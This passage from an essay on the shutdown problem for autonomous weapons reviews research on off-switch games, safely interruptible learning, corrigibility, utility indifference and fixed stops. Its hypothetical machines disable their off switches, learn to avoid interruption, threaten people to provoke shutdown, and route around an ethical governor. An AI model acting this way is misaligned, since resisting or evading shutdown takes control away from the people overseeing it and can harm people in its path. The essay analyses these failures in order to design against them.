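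The robot may also be able to get the same information elsewhere. Suppose it can send up a small drone that settles whether the item is a proper target, that doing so subtracts 1 from the value of the result, and that the human errs 10 per cent of the time. If the robot disables its switch, looks and then decides for itself, the result is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Asking the human without looking is worth 8.05. Looking first and still letting the human use the switch is worth only 7.55, because he would stop a tenth of the good attacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, which is awkward for military use because armies keep buying better sensors.

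*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result assumes a machine that already tries to serve the human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. If a drone is scored only on the missile sites it destroys, adding uncertainty would make it unsure how many it will destroy, but would give it no reason to consider why the operator said no.

### Interruptions that leave no trace in learning

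Even a machine with a sensible reward can learn the wrong lesson from people who keep stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people must shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which its owners never wanted when they stepped in to protect it from the rain.

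A weapon could similarly learn to avoid places where people tend to stop it. In another example, a machine can choose a path that gives a reward of 1 at each step but where people may interrupt it, or a path that gives 0.9 with no interruptions. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first path is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If people interrupt the machine at least half the time on the first path, that path's value falls below 1.75 and the machine does better on the second.

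Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the machine's own behaviour and keep it out of what the machine learns about the task. The machine stops, but goes on learning as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate an action's value from the reward it brings plus the value of what comes next. Suppose the next step offers a choice between finishing a job, worth 10, and halting, worth 0, and an operator forces the machine to halt. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, 10, so the interruption doesn't change its estimate. Sarsa uses the value of the action the machine took, 0, so the machine learns to avoid the situation. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by using the action the machine would have chosen without the interruption.

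The mathematical guarantee requires that pressing the button sometimes has no effect during learning, because interruptions that always succeeded could prevent the machine from exploring enough to learn its task. The chance that a press works rises towards certainty as learning continues. Occasional failures are acceptable in a simulator but would not be in an armed vehicle, so an army would have to finish this kind of learning before loading the vehicle's weapons.

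Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the reward is correct and that people interrupt only in ways the designers have specified, such as a digitally signed message. They did not know whether every learning method could be made safe in this way. Interruptions announced in advance may need a different solution. For example, if a ceasefire begins at 3 p.m., a weapon that acts as though nobody will stop it might start an attack at 2:59.

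### Corrigibility

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes this as one part of a larger problem, corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word for an AI system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. For a machine with a shutdown button, this comes to roughly five requirements. It should:

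- shut down when somebody presses the button;
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not try to get anyone to press it;
- build the same behaviour into any new machine or software that it creates;
- otherwise do its normal job well.

The third requirement is easiest to understand through utility indifference, a method that compensates the machine for shutting down. If carrying on is worth 9.5 to the machine, the designers set the reward for shutting down at exactly 9.5, so it gains nothing by resisting. If the reward is only 5, the machine still has a reason to block the button. If it is 12, the machine has a reason to provoke people into pressing the button, which an armed machine could do by aiming at them. But even at 9.5, the machine has no reason to spend effort repairing a broken radio receiver, because both outcomes are worth the same to it. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the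 announcement by the research institute where three of the paper's four authors worked, says that no proposal had met all the requirements and calls the problem "wide-open".

Later researchers have tried to change what the machine prefers. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes making shutdown the machine's final goal. If the machine escaped human control and gained access to its own off button, it would shut itself down and do no further harm. Soares and colleagues had already objected that such a machine would manipulate people into stopping it. Goldstein considers this objection less serious than it sounds, but it seems serious for a weapon, since threatening people is an effective way to make them shut it down.

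The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes designing machines to compare only outcomes that last equally long. Such a machine could prefer one ten-minute mission to another, but it would have no preference between a ten-minute mission and an hour-long one, so it would have no reason to give up anything to stay switched on. The proposal doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about what humans want. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this design can make the machine perform worse and still falls short of corrigibility, because the machine acts as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny.

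*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that the problem is using a single score. It offers a proof that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five requirements across a broad class of decision problems, though a particular machine with one score might still behave well in a particular setting. The paper proposes using several scores in strict order instead. The machine compares its options on safety first and uses its task score only to choose among equally safe options, so destroying more trucks could not make up for disobeying a stop order.

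A more optimistic answer relies on training. *The Veto Variable* attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano the argument that if trainers reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, they may produce a machine that stays correctable. This is plausible. Such trainers would be aiming for more than Hamilton's did, because the machine would learn a general habit rather than a list of forbidden tricks. But a test that contained only three penalised tricks could not distinguish a drone that had learned to accept correction from one that had learned only to avoid those three penalties.

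### Deference or a fixed stop

A deferential vehicle would spare item 18, the truck at the depot, because the officer's order is evidence that destroying it would be a mistake. A vehicle with a fixed stop, such as a prohibition in Arkin's ethical governor, would spare the truck because the order is valid, regardless of the vehicle's confidence estimate for the truck.

Deference handles surprises better than a fixed prohibition, which does nothing until somebody activates it. If nobody wrote a rule about people asleep in a cab, a deferential machine that is uncertain whether its orders cover them has a reason to ask before it fires. But deference makes the officer's authority depend on the machine's estimate of his reliability, and an officer who has to prove his judgement before a weapon will obey him is not really in command. A fixed prohibition is therefore a safer basis for stopping a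 weapon.

Obeying a mistaken order is also often less harmful than in the off-switch calculation, where a wrongly stopped attack loses all 10 points. If the target is a parked truck, the delay might lose only 1 point. Waiting is then worth 9.5 − 5.95e, which is better than acting at once unless the human is wrong more than about 84 per cent of the time.

A fixed stop that covers only firing leaves a gap. The governor checks only proposed attacks, so a score-seeking planner underneath it could still drive behind a hill, where no new prohibition would reach it. Designers can close this gap by making permission to fire depend on contact. In the earlier example, a drone that must receive a "go" before each attack scores 70 with a living operator and nothing without one, so keeping him alive and the radio working raises its score. Jamming would then prevent it from attacking, which is the problem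 Ukrainian developers were trying to avoid.

A fixed stop can also have conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the problem as designing machines that shut down on request in specified circumstances, since the right behaviour may differ between situations. A vehicle among parked trucks could be required to stop on every valid order, while commanders might want exceptions for a ship with missiles approaching. The weapon would have to judge whether each exception applied, and a machine that chooses actions by their score would have a reason to judge that it did.
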